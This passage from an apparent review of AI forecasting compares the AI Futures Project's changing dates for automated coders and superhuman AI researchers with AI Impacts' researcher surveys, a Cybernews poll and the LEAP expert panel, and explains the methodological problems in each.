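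The effect was larger still in Kokotajlo's version of the full model. When he replaced the accelerating curve with a pure exponential and kept his other settings, the predicted date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential gave 2030.

The second stage concerns "research taste", or skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but running them still requires chips, which limits how much coding alone can speed up research. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human researchers unnecessary. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated and how quickly it improves.

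In the model's third stage, AI improves itself. One milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The AI Futures Project defines it as able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. A later milestone is superintelligence, which must exceed the best people by twice as much as the best people exceed the median professional.

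The speed of this stage depends heavily on a ratio that the authors call *b*. It compares the time AI needs to double the boost it gives to research with the time the previous doubling took. Improving taste lowers *b*, and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas raises it. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months:

- With *b* = 0.7, four doublings take about 15 months, and in theory infinitely many take 20.
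- With *b* = 1.2, four doublings take 32 months, and each further one is slower.

The model behind the 2025 scenario had *b* at about 0.7. In the new model the middle estimate is 1.2, so improved taste alone would not produce an explosion. But *b* is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The continuing arrival of new chips also makes progress faster than *b* alone implies. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would within three years.

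### Five sets of dates

The milestone has changed along with the dates, which makes the revisions easy to misread.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Less help expected from AI before it fully automates coding |
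| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Evidence from the first months of 2026 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods using coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The first change came mostly from correcting the model, not from news about AI. With Lifland's middle settings, the accelerating version of the old model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before that milestone. The old model had not properly allowed for diminishing returns to research, and a bug had inflated the speed-up from partial automation. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the computing needed for experiments, and revised settings each added about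 a year.

The authors' medians moved much less, because they had never fully trusted the old model. Lifland had put his median at 2030 when versions of that model gave dates between January 2027 and December 2028, and he thinks this instinct has held up well.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed most of the delay within about three months. Kokotajlo's new date of mid-2028 was close to his original one, but it was for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder he had first forecast.

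Press reports that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to 2034 refer to the December 2025 revision. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence and the early 2030s for AI that codes on its own. Kokotajlo's personal median for the automated coder was late 2029. His date for the automated coder was 2034 only if the horizon grew exponentially, an assumption he considered but did not adopt.

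Those figures are now out of date. By November 2026 the authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Since August 2026 their forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. Their earlier forecasts did not state this condition clearly.

### Coding speed and revenue

By the summer, the group had become somewhat less confident in time horizons as a starting point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

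Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (*U* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*D*)

Here *U* is today's uplift and *D* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The part of the uplift above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model adds the feedback from faster research and lets the doubling time shrink as automation nears completion, which is probably why his final median was half a year earlier.

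Nobody knows today's uplift precisely. METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in one study but thought the result too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay fixed, an uplift of 4 implies an automated coder in September 2027, and 1.04 implies one in spring 2030. The surveys also suggest that uplift is growing much faster than he assumed. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of two months, or about three and a half months after adjusting for one unusually strong model. Staff probably overestimate the help they get, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise.

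The revenue method relates the leading company's sales to its score on Epoch's capabilities index, with sales having grown tenfold for every 15 points. The AI Futures Project extends that relationship to the sales it would expect from a company that had just built an automated coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. The project used a cruder version in December 2025. AI companies' revenue was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, which would take it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Growth in every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off long before revenue reached that amount.

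Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods. Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast in this round, had a median of January 2029 and a 60% chance by January 2030. The three authors' medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. They later changed their forecasts again in response to new evidence.

### The surprise of November 2026

In its report on Anthropic, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the company's acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

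This is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which more productive staff don't supply. The authors tried several ways of extending the new evidence to a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
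| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each extra index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last result needs the most caution because it comes from discarding nearly all the simulations and keeping those whose settings happened to be extreme. If the model leaves out something important, the remaining simulations may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth since then looked less steep. They looked for the cause of the model's failure but could not reach strong conclusions.

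Lifland's median for this milestone had been about 2030. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, TheZvi quotes Lifland on the change and agrees with its direction, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Objections and replies

Much of the technical criticism concerns the accelerating curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale. But two separate straight lines predicted those three best, which suggests that progress sped up once, apparently when reasoning models arrived, rather than continuing to accelerate.

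Kokotajlo leaned towards a similar reading in December 2025, and attributed the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning. He defended the accelerating curve on theoretical grounds, arguing that if AI will one day outperform people at tasks of any length, the horizon must eventually go to infinity. That seems right, but it can't be used to tell whether the upward bend begins in 2027 or 2040. The group's better reply was to switch to uplift, for which the shape of the curve matters less.

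The evidence is also thin. Kokotajlo said he was "quite nervous" about leaning so heavily on METR's trend, and the two extra methods were partly a response to that concern. The November revision put great weight on one report about one company. Lifland and his co-authors say other sources influenced them too, but they call the report the biggest single influence. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying the evidence could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR and is herself alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence.

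The blog Second Thoughts had earlier objected that the group's favourable grading of its scenario relied on benchmarks and data centres. By the group's own estimate at the time, AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what it had predicted. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figures. The August update gave another reason, which was that the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI's help with research is now ahead of the scenario. Naam still finds that the real research tasks AI completes are far shorter than the scenario implied.

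The model also relies on its authors' judgement. They acknowledge that only some of its settings come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They argue that a model at least lets others see the guesses, and anyone can change them on the project's website. After an online critic showed that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of the 2025 model, they agreed and paid the critic $500.

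Publishing a guess doesn't make it more reliable, though. Kokotajlo took the agreement between his three methods as some reason for confidence, but he had chosen the inputs to all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own numbers. In August, he and Kokotajlo used the same model on much the same evidence, and their forecasts were still more than two years apart. The gap was wider for the date by which each was 90% sure of an automated coder, which was April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

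Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then grew less comfortable with what people were concluding from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that evidence about automating AI research has no bearing on the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches experts in every field. People who forecast later dates mostly dispute that step. They expect progress to stall on things like collecting data outside AI research, and nothing in METR's report should change their minds. He also thinks extra computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

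The group had conceded in December 2025 that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly. Kokotajlo responded to worries about missing abilities, such as learning on the job, by saying that heavily automated research would soon find the breakthroughs needed to supply them. That could be true of gaps that more AI research can close, but the argument is weaker where progress depends on slow sources of data, such as laboratory experiments or clinical trials.

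## Surveys of published AI researchers

The AI Futures Project's dates rest on the judgement of a few forecasters, while AI Impacts has put similar questions to thousands of published AI researchers in four rounds since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

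AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both milestones concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

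| Round | 50% year for HLMI | Years away | 50% year for FAOL | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 104 or 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

Sources disagree about the date the 2022 survey forecast for HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, gives 2060 but also describes the forecast as 37 years away, which would make it 2059. Portfolio gives 2059. The difference is probably due to rounding, and it only affects whether the forecast moved 12 or 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

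That fall, the largest in the series, followed a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. Changes to the survey don't seem to explain it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical to those of earlier rounds. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents from six venues, up from 738 from two in 2022, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones. However, each round draws a new sample, whereas the LEAP panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so AI Impacts can't track changes in individuals' views.

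Forecasts for specific tasks moved less than the forecast for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average date came forward by one year. The difference is smaller as a share of the time remaining. A task that moved from 2030 to 2029 went from eight years away in 2022 to six in 2023, a cut of a quarter, while HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, a cut of about a third. Researchers in 2023 expected HLMI 14 years earlier than those in 2016 had, but gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey. The earlier HLMI date therefore can't simply reflect faster progress than expected on those tasks.

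### What researchers expected by 2031

The 2023 round provides the nearest thing to a 2031 probability. In Adamczewski's (2024) analysis of the responses, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the combined HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, and the FAOL curve does not reach 10% until 2037.

The December 2024 figure is probably slightly higher. If the newer HLMI curve has the same shape as the 2023 one but reaches 50% in 18 years instead of 24, it passes 20% around the end of 2030. This estimate is rough because the shape may have changed too.

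The typical researcher gave a lower chance than the combined 20%. Among those whom the 2023 survey asked for probabilities, the median chance of HLMI by 2033 was 10%. The average was 18.3% because a minority gave much higher answers. At least 15% of respondents gave a 0% chance, and at least 15% gave 50% or more.

The same survey asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. About 250 people gave estimates for each task. Researchers gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The song in the first row comes from the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

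| Date with at least a 50% chance | Examples |
|---|---|
| By 2028 | Building a payment processing website from scratch; writing a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a popular musician; downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help |
| By 2033 | Folding laundry; beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play |
| Later, on the chart's longer scale | Wiring a house; writing a machine learning paper; proving publishable mathematical theorems; solving a Millennium Prize Problem |

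The first row is well before the end of 2031, but the second covers dates on both sides of it. The chart of nearer milestones, which runs from about 2025 to the mid-2030s, also includes winning the Putnam mathematics competition, writing a bestselling novel, and a two-legged robot beating people in a five-kilometre race. The list includes every task from 2016, whether or not AI could already do it, so a high count of tasks "feasible by 2033" partly reflects what AI could already do.

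The survey also asked when AI could automate whole occupations. Researchers expected this to happen sooner for truck drivers and retail salespeople than for surgeons and AI researchers, which they placed on a longer timescale, alongside HLMI. Lifland and his co-authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, decades earlier than the surveyed researchers did.

They also disagree about what happens afterwards. AI Impacts described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2023 gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI vastly better than people at every profession would arrive within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within 30 years. Lifland gives a 60% chance of superintelligence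 within just three years of the automated coder, a much easier milestone than HLMI.

### From individual answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year to produce one combined curve. The headline date is the year when this curve crosses 50%.

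Reviews and press reports often call that date the median expert's forecast, as Sarma and colleagues do with 2047. It is something different. Suppose that one person, A, is confident that HLMI will come soon, and another, B, expects it much later and is less sure:

| Year | A's probability | B's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 2040 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 100% | 28% | 64% |
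| 2090 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

A's 50% year is 2030 and B's is 2090, so the median of the two dates is 2060. The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2040, two decades earlier, because A's probability is 90% by then and contributes 45 of the 50 percentage points. A's probability reaches 100% by 2060, so after that the average rises only as B's probability does.

The real curve has the same long tail. It takes 16 years to rise from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, and another 63 to reach 80% in 2110.

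Averaging the dates themselves would be worse. In 2023 the mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Averaging probabilities avoids that problem but largely ignores how confident the doubters are. As Adamczewski points out, if one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to about 5%. Averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But this method fails on the survey data because many people's fitted curves are practically at zero or 100% for much of their length, and a single such value determines the whole result.

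The choice of curve matters less. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined results hardly changed.

His preferred version combines the answers on HLMI and FAOL and takes the median probability for each year instead of the average. It reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. These choices alone put the 20% date 17 years later than in the usual HLMI curve. He is very unsure that the median is an improvement, and only moderately confident about combining the two questions. He is much more confident that summaries should show how widely respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

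The margin of error around the combined curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, although the researchers had not moved closer to agreement. More people answered in 2023, so AI Impacts could estimate the average opinion more precisely.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts uses the fixed-probabilities framing for half of its respondents and the fixed-years framing for the other half. The median answers from 2023 show how much this matters:

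| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance | 2028 | 2063 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2043 | 2093 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2073 | 2123 |
| Chance within 10 years (2033) | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years (2043) | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI, 2063) or 50 years (FAOL, 2073) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name a year gave 2043 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Those asked for the probability of HLMI by 2043 answered 30%, and they reached 50% only for 2063. In the fitted and averaged curves, the 50% point falls in roughly 2040 for the first group and 2057 for the second, 17 and 34 years after the survey. The published estimate of 2047 combines both groups. The same framing effect appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

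Nobody has shown which framing produces better forecasts. People who are shown 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that sensible dates lie within that range. Asking for the year when an event has a 90% chance of having happened could also suggest that it is bound to happen.

The effect does not account for the recent trend toward earlier forecasts. Grace and colleagues note that even the group with the later forecast in 2023, 34 years, expected HLMI sooner than both groups combined had in 2022. The shift between 2022 and 2023 was also statistically significant among people who named years.

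Forecasts of HLMI by 2031 depend on how the question is framed. The typical respondent asked to name years gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2028, while the typical respondent asked for probabilities did not reach 10% until 2033.

### Every task and every occupation

In every survey round, researchers have put full automation of labor (FAOL) more than 50 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or at most shortly afterwards.

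Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to FAOL requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the question's wording excludes deployment with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have misread the question and considered adoption anyway.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they mention two differences in how the survey presents the milestones. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This could account for some of the gap, but respondents would have to consider a collapse of science quite likely for it to explain a gap of half a century. The other difference seems a better explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate dates for four occupations and then think of a job that they expect to be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought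 of such a job is likely to give a later date than someone who has considered "every task" in the abstract.

If that is the reason, the HLMI date may be too early because people forget the difficult tasks, or the FAOL date may be too late because they focus on one occupation that is hard to automate. A third question gives some support to the HLMI date. AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending those answers at a constant pace gave a median of 19 more years, or 2042. Sixty per cent also said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, which would make the date earlier. But the calculation treats each research area separately, and HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

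The FAOL date also describes individual opinions poorly. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The average of two such clusters passes 50% mainly when the believers slightly outweigh the doubters, and few people give that year a probability near 50%. HLMI answers are spread more evenly, so the 50% date for HLMI is somewhat more meaningful.

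Adamczewski also found that HLMI results have received far more coverage than FAOL results. Reports that mention only the HLMI date of 2042 make researchers look more confident of early automation than their full answers justify. Answers to both questions imply that complete automation by 2031 is unlikely, with a chance of around one in five for HLMI and close to zero for FAOL.

### Missing researchers and old answers

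The survey invites researchers who have published at certain venues, where leading AI companies have published less and less. AI Impacts thinks these companies' staff are probably under-represented in the newest round. Most groups invited in 2023 responded at similar rates, but comparing response rates can't detect bias from leaving researchers off the invitation list.

Company staff may well have given earlier dates, since they were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were in interviews by Field and colleagues. Twenty of the 25 interviewees counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

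How much the missing staff would change the result depends on how their answers are weighted. Suppose they make up a tenth of all AI researchers, none of them replied, and they would have given HLMI an average chance of 60% by 2031, compared with 20% among other researchers. Adding them in proportion to their numbers would raise the overall average only to 24%. If seeing unreleased systems gives them better information, their answers would deserve extra weight and would change the result much more, although their financial stake in AI is a reason for caution.

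In the first three rounds, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. A change in who responds could therefore shift the forecast date even if nobody changed their mind.

The delay in publishing results is a more serious weakness. In the 21 months between the newest survey and its publication, the longest 50% time horizon on METR's chart grew at least 24-fold, and the AI Futures Project published four sets of forecast dates.

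In July 2025, AlexChalk posted *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* on an online forum to ask for newer surveys. Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon", but they came out more than a year later. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still presented 2047 as the latest estimate from a large survey, although AI Impacts had already collected answers pointing to 2042.

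Researchers might give an earlier date today, since the December 2024 round came just before most of the recent gains in coding and research. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two rounds. At that rate it would have moved another seven or eight years by September 2026, to around 2035, but this projection is unreliable because the date barely changed between 2016 and 2022.

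### The Cybernews poll

The 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 gave far earlier dates. According to Playtech, 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Including those who said that it already exists, 66% placed it no later than October 2031. On AI that improves itself with little human involvement, 26.2% said that it already exists and another 21.4% expected it within two years.

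These figures can't show that researchers' expectations have jumped since 2024, because Cybernews's definition of AGI is much easier to meet than AI Impacts's definition of HLMI, which includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. A researcher could tell Cybernews that AGI is already here and give AI Impacts a date of 2042 for HLMI without contradiction.

The sample is also weak. Even if the 103 respondents had been chosen at random, the 66% result would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, giving a range of 57% to 75%. A bigger problem is that an online poll can attract people with strong views about AI, and the margin of error does not account for this. Cybernews also accepted people who had contributed only to preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed, whereas AI Impacts invited authors from six selective venues and analysed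 15 times as many responses.

Some answers suggest that respondents used the terms loosely. About 6% said that superintelligence, which would considerably exceed the best human experts across many fields, already exists, although none of the models that Epoch AI tested met even its standard for an employee. 52.4% of respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% placed AGI in the present or the next five years, so at least 18% must hold both views. These views are consistent for respondents who put AGI in the future, but they require predicting when a discovery will be made, which is much harder than extending a trend.

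## A panel of experts, superforecasters and the public

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people about once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and finished the tenth round, or wave, in July 2026. The two newest waves were about AI's risks and benefits, and the institute reported them in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Most of the capability forecasts come from earlier waves.

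A wave has five or six questions. Members answer with probabilities, dates or quantities, and explain their reasoning in writing.

### Who sits on the panel

By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Murphy and colleagues wanted the kind of expert policymakers would consult. They found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and economists through citations, conferences and an existing panel of prominent economists. They looked for industry experts who had helped build leading models or worked at heavily funded AI companies, and approached policy researchers at organisations such as Brookings and RAND. Twenty of the industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

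"Expert" is therefore a much broader term here than in the AI Impacts surveys. This made little difference in the first three waves, because the four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, with few statistically significant gaps between them. Including economists and policy researchers therefore did not make the panel's dates later.

The people who accepted the invitation differed as a group from those on the lists. Murphy and colleagues listed about 4,000 people, of whom 280 took part, and others joined on the recommendation of people already invited. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, compared with 14% of those invited. The researchers defined such ties loosely, counting anyone who worked on AI safety. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents.

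The researchers correct for this by giving more weight to members of under-represented groups, so that the weighted panel resembles the original list. This raises the laboratories' share to 16% and lowers effective altruism's to 12%, but it barely changes the main results. Weighting can't show whether the laboratory staff who declined to join think like those who did, but LEAP at least includes some of the company researchers whom AI Impacts probably misses.

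The 60 superforecasters came through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of people with excellent forecasting records. Most of them qualified by finishing one year in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

The public group is about 1,400 US adults, mostly people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier online studies. The researchers recruited extra Republicans over 50 and extra people with no education beyond high school, then weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. The sample is still unusually engaged. To check whether careless answers explained the public's lower expectations, Murphy and colleagues compared participants who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

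Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules similar to the Brier score. Some questions resolve within months and others after decades, so the institute can eventually check whether people whose short-term forecasts are accurate hold distinctive views about the long term.

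The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2031

The figures below come from the spring 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, from its earlier reports *Wave 2* (2025) and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, and from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). They are medians unless marked otherwise in the table. A dash means the institute's summary gives no figure for that group.

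| Question | Survey | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year when an AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more | April–May 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year when AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting | Published February 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Year when three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | November–December 2025 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
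| Best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | 33% | Top quarter: 60% or more | – |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | August–September 2025 | 20% | Similar | Similar |
| Share of LEAP's experts who will call "embodiment" a serious limitation of AI at the end of 2030 | August–September 2025 | 50% | – | 25% to 35% |

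The dates for eight-hour tasks imply a sharp slowdown. In the same survey, the median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Experts expected the increase from 3.4 hours to eight, which is 1.2 doublings, to take about four years, or more than three years per doubling. Superforecasters' forecasts imply about 20 months per doubling, and the public's imply nearly eight years. METR's slowest estimate of the actual doubling time is about seven months.

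The survey's timing may explain part of this. When it opened on 20 April 2026, METR's longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes. Most members had probably answered by then. If the horizon doubles every seven months from that new high, it will reach eight hours in about January 2027. The experts' date of 2030 looks late unless progress on METR's tasks slows abruptly, although METR may need better tests of long tasks before anyone can tell.

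The Millennium Prize and embodiment forecasts are the oldest in the table. For the Millennium Prize, the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The implied yearly chance rises only from a little over 4% between the survey and 2030 to about 7% during the 2030s, if it hasn't happened by then. For 2030, a quarter of experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

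Some of that disagreement is about the rules. The prize's organisers wait at least two years after publication before they pay out, and in the only case so far the gap was more than seven years. Several members thought this made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI becomes. Others gave high forecasts because they interpreted "substantially assist" broadly.

The institute designed its survey wave on AI research and development around the possibility that AI could speed up its own improvement. The median expert forecast a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on the institute's report, GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems, so each problem moves the score by almost seven points. The top quarter of superforecasters forecast at least 60%, which is a more useful figure to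 watch.

The question about tiny companies measures AI capability less directly. Three firms with five employees could each be valued at $10 billion because AI does nearly all their work, or because investors are too optimistic. The median member of every group gave this outcome a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

"Embodiment" means acting in the physical world through a body. On this question, members predicted what the panel's experts would think at the end of 2030. The middle half of experts answered between 30% and 75%. Those who expected robotics to stop being a serious problem often mentioned Waymo's self-driving cars, which already drive on real streets. Doubters replied that training a robot requires data from robots at work, which is slow and expensive to collect at scale. Many expected farms and building sites to be especially difficult. The median expert predicted that self-driving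 cars would make 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030.

### Will AI match the superforecasters?

People disagreed about how to interpret the forecast that AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' predictions with those a group of superforecasters made in 2024. In a blog post on the panel's fifth wave, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" because their median date for AI to beat them, 2028, was the earliest among the three groups.

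Good Judgment objected that the post had left out most of the explanation. In the full report, many superforecasters argued that AI would pass the test early for reasons that had little to do with judgment. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data helps a lot. Several AI systems take the test every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. The human and AI scores also come from different questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was.

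The objection is fair. The dates in the blog post were correct, but a person can expect AI to pass a test soon because they think the test is weak. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, and the institute was also reporting on its own benchmark.

By July 2026 the best systems had caught up with the superforecasters, at least on the benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several systems and the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median even on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events and so require more judgment. A few months earlier, Good Judgment had said that people were well ahead on those questions.

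Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the institute was comparing improving machines with a human score fixed in 2024. The institute accepts that its statistical method for comparing the two becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new superforecasts in the autumn.

A live contest avoids that problem. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems did much worse than the team of the best ten. The professionals are not LEAP's superforecasters, but both comparisons suggest that the best AI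 systems are now about level with very good human forecasters.

### The AGI question

The experts' answers to LEAP's AGI question in spring 2026 imply a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

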